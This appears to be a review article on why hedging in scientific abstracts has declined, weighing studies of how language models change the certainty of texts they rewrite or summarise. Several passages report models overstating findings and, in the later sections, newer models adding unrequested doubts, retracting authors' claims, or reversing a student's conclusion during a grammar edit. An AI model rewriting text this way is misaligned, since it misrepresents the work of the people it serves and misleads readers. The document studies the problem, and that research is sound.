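Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, measured hedging in research articles in the journal *Science*. According to OncoDaily, they searched more than 2,600 articles from 1997 to 2021 for about 50 hedging terms, and the rate of hedging fell from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words. That is a drop from about 58 hedges to 34 in a 5,000-word article.

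The journal's executive editor, Valda Vinson, offered explanations other than overclaiming. Editors had increasingly asked authors for more supporting information, which would leave them with less to hedge. *Science* had also moved more of its papers into the research-article format, which it once reserved for a few landmark findings whose authors may have been especially careful. If either explanation is right, readers no longer needed some of the lost hedges. The list of terms also included "approximately", which often describes a measurement rather than a doubt. Wei, one of the study's authors, said that the study doesn't show what caused the decline.

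Hedging in *Science* declined slowly, by about 2.2% a year. Jang and colleagues' two groups of machine learning papers are only about two and a half years apart on average, so a decline at that pace would have reduced hedging by about 6%, a quarter of what they found. An existing trend could therefore explain the whole decline in machine learning only if hedging there was already falling several times faster than in *Science*.

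Hedging has declined on a similar scale in other fields. Yang and Guo found that hedges became 36% to 40% rarer between 1960 and 2020 in all four of the fields they studied. Most of the drop came before 1990 in physics and mechanical engineering, and after 1990 in history and education. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that hedges made up almost one word in a hundred in health and medicine abstracts from the 1950s, and that their frequency has since nearly halved. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that Poole and colleagues found a decline in hedges and an increase in boosters in biochemistry articles.

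The decline was not universal. Yang and Guo describe a study of articles from 1965 to 2015 in which hedging fell in applied linguistics and sociology but rose in biology and electrical engineering. Between 1966 and 2016, hedging also rose in doctoral dissertations in science and engineering, while it fell in those in the humanities and social sciences. Even within applied linguistics, hedging in abstracts had recently increased. Yang and Guo think the results may conflict because researchers examined different fields and different sections of the texts.

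Because of this history, researchers measuring AI's effect on hedging have no single "normal" trend to compare recent papers with. In physics, a steep decline levelled off in 1990 without any obvious event to explain it. If researchers assume that hedging would have stayed flat after 2022 without AI, they will overestimate how much AI reduced it in fields where it was already falling and underestimate this in fields where it was rising.

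### How many papers have AI help

AI's possible effect on hedging also depends on how many authors use AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated this in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* for 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers published from 2017 to 2025. For 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT, they extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to predict how often authors would have used it without AI.

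Take the word "these". By the old trend, it should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. AI editing can only add "these" to abstracts that would otherwise lack it, which is 67% of them. So even if every edited abstract gained the word, models must have edited at least 17/67, or about 25%, of all abstracts. In general, if *q* is the observed share of texts with a marker word and *p* is the expected share, the share with AI help is at least

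(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Tracking one word gives only a minimum for the share of AI-edited abstracts, because many of them won't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for texts containing any word from a larger set. If nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one of these words, the minimum is close to the true share. In simulated data where they knew the true share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

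By this estimate, 89% of the papers from December 2025 had some AI help, up from 52% across 2024. A paper counts even if a model edited only one paragraph, so longer papers are more likely to count. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word passages from each. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussions and 67% from abstracts showed signs of AI, compared with 32% from methods sections.

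Discussions are therefore among the sections where AI help is most common, and they are also where authors tend to explain their doubts. Yet all three studies that compare hedging before and after ChatGPT look at abstracts. An abstract has room for only a hedge or two, so a language model could barely affect hedging there while affecting it much more in the discussion.

The estimates also allow a rough test of whether AI editing alone could explain the fall in hedging in machine learning. If authors who don't use AI hedge as much as ever, AI-assisted abstracts must account for the entire 22.8% fall. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer-science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to all their later papers and the models had deleted every hedge from the abstracts they modified, hedging would have fallen by about 22.5%,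 slightly less than it did.

That estimate may be too low. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier teams estimated AI use in the same computer-science abstracts at 35% and 18%, because the results depend on the comparison models and prompts. They estimate that AI helped with 9% of biomedical abstracts in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. If machine-learning authors adopted AI at that pace, models helped with about 35% of Jang and colleagues' later abstracts, and those AI-assisted abstracts would need to have lost about 65% of their hedges to account for the decline. If the share was twice as high, which is plausible for people who build these systems, a loss of about a third would be enough. Experiments on single texts could test whether models remove that many hedges.

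Medicine is harder to fit into this account. Hedging in medical preprints was above its earlier trend in 2023 and 2024, although half of all abstracts in the field have had AI help. If AI editing generally removes hedges, hedging should be declining there. Preprints differ from the published papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, and the pandemic makes the earlier trend unreliable. Still, widespread AI use evidently doesn't guarantee less hedging than that trend would predict.

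### Other explanations for the recent fall

Machine-learning researchers changed topics after 2022, and many began to study language models. Researchers need "may" less when they report that a new system beats others than when they try to explain why a method works. If papers reporting new systems became more common, hedging would fall even if nobody changed how they wrote. Hubarava and Ineichen sorted the abstracts in each field into as many as ten topics and found similar changes in style across several of them, so the growth of one topic can't explain all of the changes. But they say their analysis doesn't measure how much the mix of topics contributed. Jang and colleagues also leave an analysis that accounts for topic to future work.

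The choice of words to count can matter as much as the choice of papers. "Potential" became more common with AI, and in 2023 and 2024 its use was far above its earlier trend in both AI and medical abstracts. Jang and colleagues count "potentially" as a hedge but not "potential". If they counted both, hedging might appear steady or rising, although an author who praises the "potential" of a new drug is hardly expressing doubt. Conversely, if a model changed "may cause" to "is consistent with", their count would fall even though the claim was no bolder.

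Authors may also pick up AI's style from reading AI-written text. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened in speech, but also that some authors now avoid words known as signs of AI. They don't know which effect is stronger, though they think both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. If imitation partly explains the fall in hedging, language models would still be a cause, but telling them to preserve hedges would not reverse it. Imitation would also blur comparisons like Sanger and Maurer's, since authors who had never used a chatbot could write abstracts that look AI-influenced.

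AI editing probably explains some of the recent decline in hedging in machine learning and engineering papers. Hedging has fallen faster in machine learning than it did earlier in *Science*, and in engineering it has fallen most where other signs of AI are present. The evidence doesn't show that AI explains most of the decline, and it gives little reason to expect the same decline in every field.

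Comparing countries would be a stronger test. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, 85% of papers whose first authors were in South Korea had AI help, compared with 28% in the United Kingdom. If AI editing removes hedges, hedging should have fallen much further below its old trend in Korean papers than in British papers in the same journals and on the same topics. None of these studies makes that comparison.

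## What models do to the certainty of a text they rewrite or summarise

In an experiment, researchers can compare a text before and after an AI edit to see what changed in each sentence, which they can't do with published abstracts alone. Some have asked models to reword findings and checked whether the result sounds more certain. Others have asked models to summarise papers and checked whether the summary claims more than the paper does.

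### Rewording single findings

Belem and colleagues took 397 sentences stating findings from published papers and had five models each rewrite every sentence twice, once as a paraphrase and once as if for *The New York Times*. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with its source. The rewrite counted as distorted if the judge rated either version as even slightly more certain than the other.

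When paraphrasing, the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings. In news style, they changed up to 75%. In this table, a ratio above 1 means that a model raised certainty more often than it lowered it. The last two columns are from a separate test on whole abstracts:

| Model | Paraphrases distorted | News versions distorted | Increases per decrease | Claims distorted in whole abstracts | Increases per decrease in whole abstracts |
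|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 15.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 22.8% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.8% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 18.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 15.8% | 3.6 |

Often a model changes only a verb. When Gemini paraphrased the claim that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, it changed "may be" to "is". Another source sentence stated that some studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make wounds regenerate. Rewriting this in news style, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 all wrote that scientists or researchers had "discovered" that growth factors can do this, while GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence".

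Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often. Belem and colleagues ran a similar test on 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which the models paraphrased or simplified for patients. The models distorted a smaller share of these sentences (12.5% to 38.3%). GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, whereas Llama made about six increases for every ten decreases. So the same model can shift certainty differently in research findings and in medical reports.

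The results also depended on how certain the source was. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative quarter of findings sound more certain. The same models made 20% to 50% of the most confident quarter sound less certain. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sentence that already sounds certain can hardly sound more so. But these changes make weak and strong claims sound more alike, which reduces resolution. Llama showed the same pattern, even though its increases and decreases cancelled out overall.

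Most of the changes were slight. The rate in news style falls to between 4.3% and 15.6% if only rewrites that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain count. Even then, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Belem and colleagues also checked news stories that people had written about the same findings, and 23.9% counted as distorted when slight changes were included. That is well below the models' rates, but the journalists may have had more information about each study and weren't following the same instructions.

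The instructions probably increased distortion in the paraphrases. Belem and colleagues told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which discourages keeping the author's wording, the simplest way to preserve certainty. People who ask for polishing don't usually forbid the model to reuse their words. The models had no such rule for the X-ray paraphrases and distorted only 24% to 38% of them. Belem and colleagues explain the gap between science and medicine differently. They suggest that training data contains many general scientific claims, so models may fall back on familiar phrasing, but that models have no prior information about a particular patient.

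### How far to trust the judge

The 129 people who checked the judge's work agreed with each other only weakly, so there is no firm human standard to compare it with. While developing the method, Belem and colleagues also tested the judge on sentence pairs with known answers. It detected 91 of 100 deliberate increases in certainty and 99 of 100 deliberate decreases. But it also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs whose sentences were meant to be equally certain, and nine of those were increases. False alarms may therefore account for some, but not most, of the measured distortion.

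Some of the judge's ratings also look wrong. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model simplified this to say that it is difficult to tell whether there is any fluid. The judge rated the simplified version as clearly more certain, although both sentences leave the question open. Belem and colleagues chose this example because two automatic measures gave conflicting results for it, so it isn't typical.

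The other measure, a classifier trained on human ratings, found less distortion, in 25% to 36% of the paraphrased findings. It still found more increases than decreases in certainty for every model except GPT-5.4-nano. The main conclusion therefore holds under both measures, though the exact percentages depend on which one is used.

### Whole abstracts and repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues ran the test closest to what authors do when they polish a paper. They took 500 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, and asked the models to rephrase each one at about the same length in an academic tone, and also to summarise it in one sentence. The judge matched the claims in the two versions before comparing their certainty.

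Across the two tasks, the models distorted 15% to 25% of claims, or about one in an abstract with five findings. They made claims sound more certain 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they made them sound less certain. The imbalance was much smaller in the tests on single sentences, where two of the models raised and lowered certainty almost equally often.

Models may behave differently with longer texts, but the difference could also come from the judge. Nobody has compared its verdicts on whole abstracts with human ones. For medical reports, Belem and colleagues tested the judge on 160 pairs with a known answer, although they also used these pairs to improve its instructions. They had no such pairs for academic abstracts, and they describe these results as initial evidence. The judge also compares only claims that appear in both versions, so it could miss cases where a model deletes a caveat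 along with its claim.

Authors often run a manuscript through a model more than once. To test whether distortion builds up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first round. With X-ray sentences, the change kept growing, and the share that Claude had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one sentence about fluid around the lungs, "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models had more hedges to remove.

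### Larger models

Four of the five models are either the small, cheap versions that companies sell alongside their main ones or small enough to run on a personal computer. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the companies, but only on news writing and X-ray paraphrases. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the news versions, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4-nano (44.3%).

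The full GPT-5.4 also changed direction between tasks. It raised certainty in only 15.1% of its news versions and, by subtraction, lowered it in 31.0%. With X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% of cases and lowered it in only 2.8%. This supports the view that models don't consistently raise or lower certainty. Inflating certainty is common among the small models, but a large one could lower it, depending on the task.

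AI editing alone could explain the decline in hedging in machine-learning abstracts only if models deleted between a third and two-thirds of the hedges in the abstracts they edit. In these experiments, most of the small models raised the certainty of at least half of the most tentative findings, which makes a loss of a third plausible. But a sentence can become more certain without losing a hedge, and models might change much less when authors ask only for light polishing.

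### Summaries that broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and some of them also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two people checked each text for broad conclusions, which could be generic claims, results in the present tense or recommendations. A third person, who didn't know which texts were summaries, checked 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with them (0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

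Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Depending on the prompt, the number rose to 46–87 in DeepSeek's summaries, 65–80 in ChatGPT-4o's and 76–93 in Llama 3.3's. Subtracting the original 20 gives an overgeneralisation rate of 26% to 73% for these models. The Claude models stayed much closer to the abstracts, adding at most 20 broad conclusions.

A model's summary can leave out details that limit a finding. A trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the placebo or the 26 weeks.

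Many of the other cases are milder. An abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". This counts as an overgeneralisation, although DeepSeek still specified adults with obesity and kept the cautious verb. In Peters and Chin-Yee's detailed breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. The headline figure therefore largely measures changes of tense, and many of these summaries may be less misleading than the one about dulaglutide. Peters and colleagues later studied how people interpret such sentences.

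The result also applies mainly to medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, so summaries could add few more. When asked simply to summarise these abstracts, the four older models produced broad conclusions for 83 to 91 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts. Top medical journals often report results in the past tense, so any switch to the present stands out.

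Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that human experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, which makes such conclusions just over twice as common, not 4.85 times.

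The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, so it is possible to shorten a paper without broadening its claims. However, the comparison covered GPT models and DeepSeek but not the Claude models, which were more faithful. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate and might have done worse.

### Are newer models better?

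Peters and Chin-Yee tested the most recent models in their study in March 2025, and companies have since replaced them with stronger ones. Newer models in the study mostly overgeneralised more than older ones, so there is no reason to assume that progress has solved the problem. There seems to be no direct replication with current models.

The closest recent evidence is *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), in which models such as GPT-6-Astra were asked whether anyone had already studied a given research question. This task differs from summarising a single paper, but it also requires a model to describe what earlier papers established. For questions from newly accepted papers, models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had answered all or nearly all of the question. In 34 of these cases, the earlier paper differed from the question in several important ways, such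 as its setting or method. Recent models can therefore still overstate what a paper covers.

Zyskind also gave 22 models the same questions and papers. When asked for a yes or no, the more capable models were better at judging whether a question was still open. But they also had a larger gap between this judgement and what they wrote in ordinary answers.

### Why models might change the certainty

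#### Habits of genre

Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more when they rewrote texts in a news style than when they paraphrased them. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the rewrites' length and similarity in meaning to the source. The models may be reproducing the style of the texts they learned from, since science journalists tend to present findings confidently.

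Academic papers could have a similar influence. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models pick up broad claims from their training texts, because human experts also overgeneralise, for example from Western samples to all people. The 88 broad abstracts from science journals fit this explanation. But this can't be the only cause, since models also raised the certainty of X-ray findings, and radiologists have established ways of expressing doubt.

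#### Shortening

A model that shortens a sentence may remove its hedges as a side effect, because cutting a phrase like "the evidence suggests that" saves four words and leaves the main claim intact. In tests by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But even among news-style rewrites within one word of the original length, several models raised the certainty of about 45% to 55%, so shortening explains only part of the problem.

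#### What the model treats as true

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims that fit what they learned in training and weaken those that don't. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed the claims it had rewritten. The answers had almost no relationship with how the certainty changed (a correlation of about −0.1).

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested more extreme claims in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which matched a model's existing beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the result of a large study. Models summarised the versions that contradicted their beliefs less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", and others reversed the claim without indicating the change.

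These results are compatible. Many of the documents contained false mathematics, health misinformation or social bias, which models tend strongly to reject. Summaries were mostly faithful on political and moral questions, where the models had no confident answer. A typical research finding is probably more like those questions, so this tendency would have little influence on how a model rewrites it. But an author whose result contradicts established knowledge has more reason to check a summary, and should look for understated certainty as well as overstated certainty.

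#### Training on human preferences

Companies train models partly on people's choices between answers. If people prefer answers that sound decisive and widely applicable, this training could teach models to avoid hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as one reason models overgeneralise. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models began to favour confident wording after such training, but that work tested how models answer questions, not how they rewrite a text.

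Zahraei and colleagues come closer because they tested the same models at successive stages of training. Tulu-3 70B, a large model, had a faithfulness gap of 4.2 points after learning from example answers and 31.2 points after also learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a separate training run without safety examples, learning from preferences still raised the gap from 8.7 to 20.2 points, so safety examples can't be the only cause.

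This shows that preference training can make summaries less faithful, but not that it makes them too confident, because the models mostly weakened, refused or reversed claims. Researchers could test for overconfidence by comparing how the same model rewrites hedged findings before and after preference training.

### Instructions and settings

To reduce distortion, Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, not to make anything up, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions, averaged across the models. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

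This removes the overall tendency towards certainty, but about 40% of the rewrites are still distorted. The rule against copying phrases, which was still in the paraphrasing prompt, may be part of the cause.

A general request for accuracy can make a model overgeneralise more. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation on medical abstracts rose from 26% to 67%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, though they haven't tested this explanation. The prompt also didn't define inaccuracy, so a model could get every fact right and still generalise the findings by putting them in the present tense.

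Asking models to work step by step did not significantly change overgeneralisation. In Zahraei and colleagues' study, prompting models to reason before summarising made some of them less faithful. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between claims it accepted and claims it rejected grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Another option is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. But Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain.

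The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results could be right. A temperature of 0 strengthens a model's existing tendencies, so it will help when the model's most likely wording stays close to the source and do harm when that wording is a confident paraphrase. Neither study tested this explanation. Many people use chatbots through apps that don't let them change the temperature.

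Switching models isn't a reliable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries overgeneralised least. A year later, in tests by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted certainty in about three-quarters of its news versions and had the highest ratio of increases to decreases in certainty on whole abstracts. A model that preserves the scope of a finding may not preserve its certainty, and a company's newer models may not behave like its older ones.

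### Checking the result separately

Checking the text after the model has written it is more promising. Zyskind had models compare their descriptions of earlier papers with the papers themselves, using the full text where it was available. The models rejected 31 of the 34 overstatements about newly accepted papers. In a larger test, they rejected 120 of 138 overstatements and kept 230 of 245 correct descriptions.

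Zyskind then used these checks to build new answers. When all the models worked from the same papers, the share of answers that plainly said an open question was open rose from 52% to 92%. Telling a model to begin with its judgement raised the share only to 63%, because the model then described earlier work in a way that made the question sound partly answered.

Authors could give a model the draft and the edited version and ask which claims now sound stronger or weaker. Belem and colleagues suggest having a program reject rewrites that fail such a comparison, but they haven't tested it. Their own judge recognised nearly all of the deliberate changes, but gave inconsistent answers when the difference was small. A check like this would therefore probably catch "may reduce" becoming "reduces", but it could also raise false alarms about harmless rewording.

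### Whether authors notice

None of this reaches readers if authors restore the original wording, but even a request to correct the grammar can bring changes that an author needs to catch. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. The models also had an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes in content.

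In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without a chatbot found theirs, yet were about as satisfied with the result. These participants chose how much to use the chatbot and may have cared less about the essay to begin with, but their answers show that people can be satisfied with a text even when they notice it sounds less like them.

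*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts for an imaginary conference, some AI-generated and some human-written. Payments were designed to make them take the task seriously. Participants who didn't know the source made fewer changes to the AI-generated abstracts, often because they found them easier to read. When participants knew the source, they edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written ones.

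Fluent text may therefore get less scrutiny, which would make a missing "may" easier to overlook. Experience seems to matter, since participants with a PhD edited the AI-generated abstracts more heavily. But much of the editing concerned style, such as improving the flow between sentences, and the participants were working on other people's research. Someone who ran the study is more likely to notice that a claim has become too strong. In Gravel and colleagues' experiment, authors editing their own abstracts found important omissions in ChatGPT's versions. None of these experiments counted how many hedges a model removed and how many the authors restored.

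## When models add caution instead of removing it

Authors who check an AI edit for missing hedges may also find doubts they never expressed. Liao and colleagues call this defensive writing, meaning that a rewrite narrows or questions a claim when nothing in the material given to the model supports the change. They tested whether recent GPT models do this to correct overclaiming or to answer objections that a reviewer could raise. In the first case, the added caution warns readers about weak evidence, but in the second it has little to do with the evidence.

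### Counting added doubts

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release, so no chatbot had helped write them. The paragraphs compare the work with earlier research, state its contributions, analyse results or discuss what they mean. The team gave twelve models each paragraph, with a sentence saying which part of the paper it came from, and asked them to revise it "so that it holds up under peer review". The models received nothing else from the paper.

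Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then looked for sentences with ungrounded qualifications, without knowing who had written each text. It counted three kinds:

- statements that the results do not show something
- limitations or alternative explanations that the original paragraph doesn't mention
- vague restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings"

The main measure is the number of such sentences per 100 words:

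*R* = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) / (words)

DeepSeek also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, softened, retracted or dropped them. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or confines it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the rewrite says it is false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

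One paper introduces ACML, a method for communication between software agents, and concludes, "The results imply that ACML is a general model". GPT-6-astra's version reads, "these findings do not establish general applicability". This is a retraction, because it denies the paper's conclusion.

To check the counts, the researchers planted sentences of known types in the originals. DeepSeek flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations. Retractions are harder to identify. In a sample of 762 claims, DeepSeek found 11 retractions, while two other models found 17 each. All three models found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

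### Newer GPT versions add more

The first two columns of figures give ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, and the last two give the share of the authors' claims that each model changed when preparing the text for review:

| Writer | Polishing only | Preparing for review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
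| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
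| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

At GPT-6-astra's rate, a 128-word paragraph, the average length of the originals, would contain about 1.2 ungrounded qualifications. Only about one original in 20 contained any. Softening increased gradually from version to version, but retraction rose sharply with GPT-6-astra, which retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyse results.

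All GPT versions from 5.1 on ran with the same high reasoning setting, so that setting can't explain the differences among them. The Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no qualifications. Grok 4.7 added nearly as many as GPT-5.5, mostly in discussion paragraphs, so the pattern isn't limited to GPT models.

A model given only one paragraph might add doubts because it doesn't have the paper's results. Liao and colleagues therefore gave the models a fact sheet covering a paper's methods and all its results, and asked them to write the paragraphs from scratch. The gaps between models shrank, but GPT-6-astra still added the most caution. Every discussion paragraph it wrote contained at least one ungrounded qualification, so missing results can't be the whole explanation.

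### The request matters more than the audience

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the paragraphs the same and varied the request. These are the results for GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| Request | GPT-6-astra: softened | GPT-6-astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened | Claude Opus 5.5: retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Polish for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
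| Polish for a leading conference | 11% | 0.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under harsh review | 33% | 5.8% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | – | – |
| State claims as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | – | – |

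The retraction rate for holding up under review is 6.0% here and 7.9% in the main experiment, where the prompt did not forbid adding results, numbers or citations.

When asked only to polish a paper, no model produced a version with more qualifications than the authors had written, even if the paper was going to a leading conference. Asking a model to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect than asking it to address a reviewer's concerns, although authors might make either request with the same goal.

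The last two requests suggest that models don't add qualifications only to defend a text against reviewers. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6-astra added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, about 80% of the 0.77 it added when the text had to hold up under review. When asked to match each claim to the evidence, it added 0.39. Any request to check the claims seems to produce most of the effect, and naming a reviewer's concerns increases it.

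Authors who want to avoid overclaiming may ask a model to match their wording to the evidence. A model given only one paragraph lacks most of that evidence, so it may soften a claim that a table elsewhere in the paper supports.

Liao and colleagues also had models review a paragraph and then revise it in response to their own criticism. After one round, the three GPT versions tested had retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one paper, "this network has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length, but 24% to 30% of the original claims had disappeared.

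The procedure encourages some of this caution because the models had to address criticisms without adding results or analyses, which made concession the easiest response. But Claude Opus 5.5 rarely retracted anything under the same rules. When models instead polished a paragraph three times, the number of ungrounded qualifications stayed at the level of the originals.

### Whether the caution was justified

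A doubt can be correct even if the model had no evidence for it, so two PhD students read the full papers and judged what GPT-6-astra had done when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. They examined 58 claims, including all 46 that DeepSeek had marked as retracted.

The students agreed that the rewrites had changed 48 of the claims. Both judged 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and they did not agree on either verdict for the other 10. The warranted changes included all 20 made to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted, and the unnecessary ones included all 4 made to claims that both considered well supported.

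They were more reluctant than DeepSeek to call a change a retraction, and agreed on only 18 retractions. Both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. If only those 18 count, GPT-6-astra retracted about 3.7% of the authors' claims in response to this request, rather than 9.5%.

One warranted retraction concerns a paper on a method for finding which words influence a model's output. The paper reports better results on datasets of short sentences and explains that these are simpler. GPT-6-astra objected that the comparison didn't separate length from other features of the datasets, and the full paper never does so. Another paper concludes that the journal *eLife*'s plain-language summaries simplify the science more. GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but it had not seen the paper's readability scores, which support this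 conclusion.

The added qualifications did less well than the retractions. The two students checked 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students judged 36 of the 60 redundant, meaning correct but of no use to a careful reader, often because the original had already limited the claim. They agreed that 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

These two kinds of caution could have opposite effects on resolution, readers' ability to tell strong claims from weak ones. The retractions mainly concerned overstated claims and untested explanations, so they could help readers identify weak points. But GPT-6-astra put at least one ungrounded qualification in almost every paragraph that analyses results. If strong and weak results both come with disclaimers, readers can't use the disclaimers to tell them apart.

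The evidence for this comes from only two judges and a few dozen sentences, all from computer science. The models also worked from a single paragraph, and their doubts might be better targeted if authors uploaded the whole manuscript.

### Telling a model to leave doubts out

Models also add caution outside research papers. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol to expand 25 business drafts into "rigorous" reports for a supervisor. The request didn't mention a reviewer, but the model added 59 defensive statements across the reports. One draft set a target for cutting processing times, and the model added that delivering the technology would not prove that the project had met its objectives.

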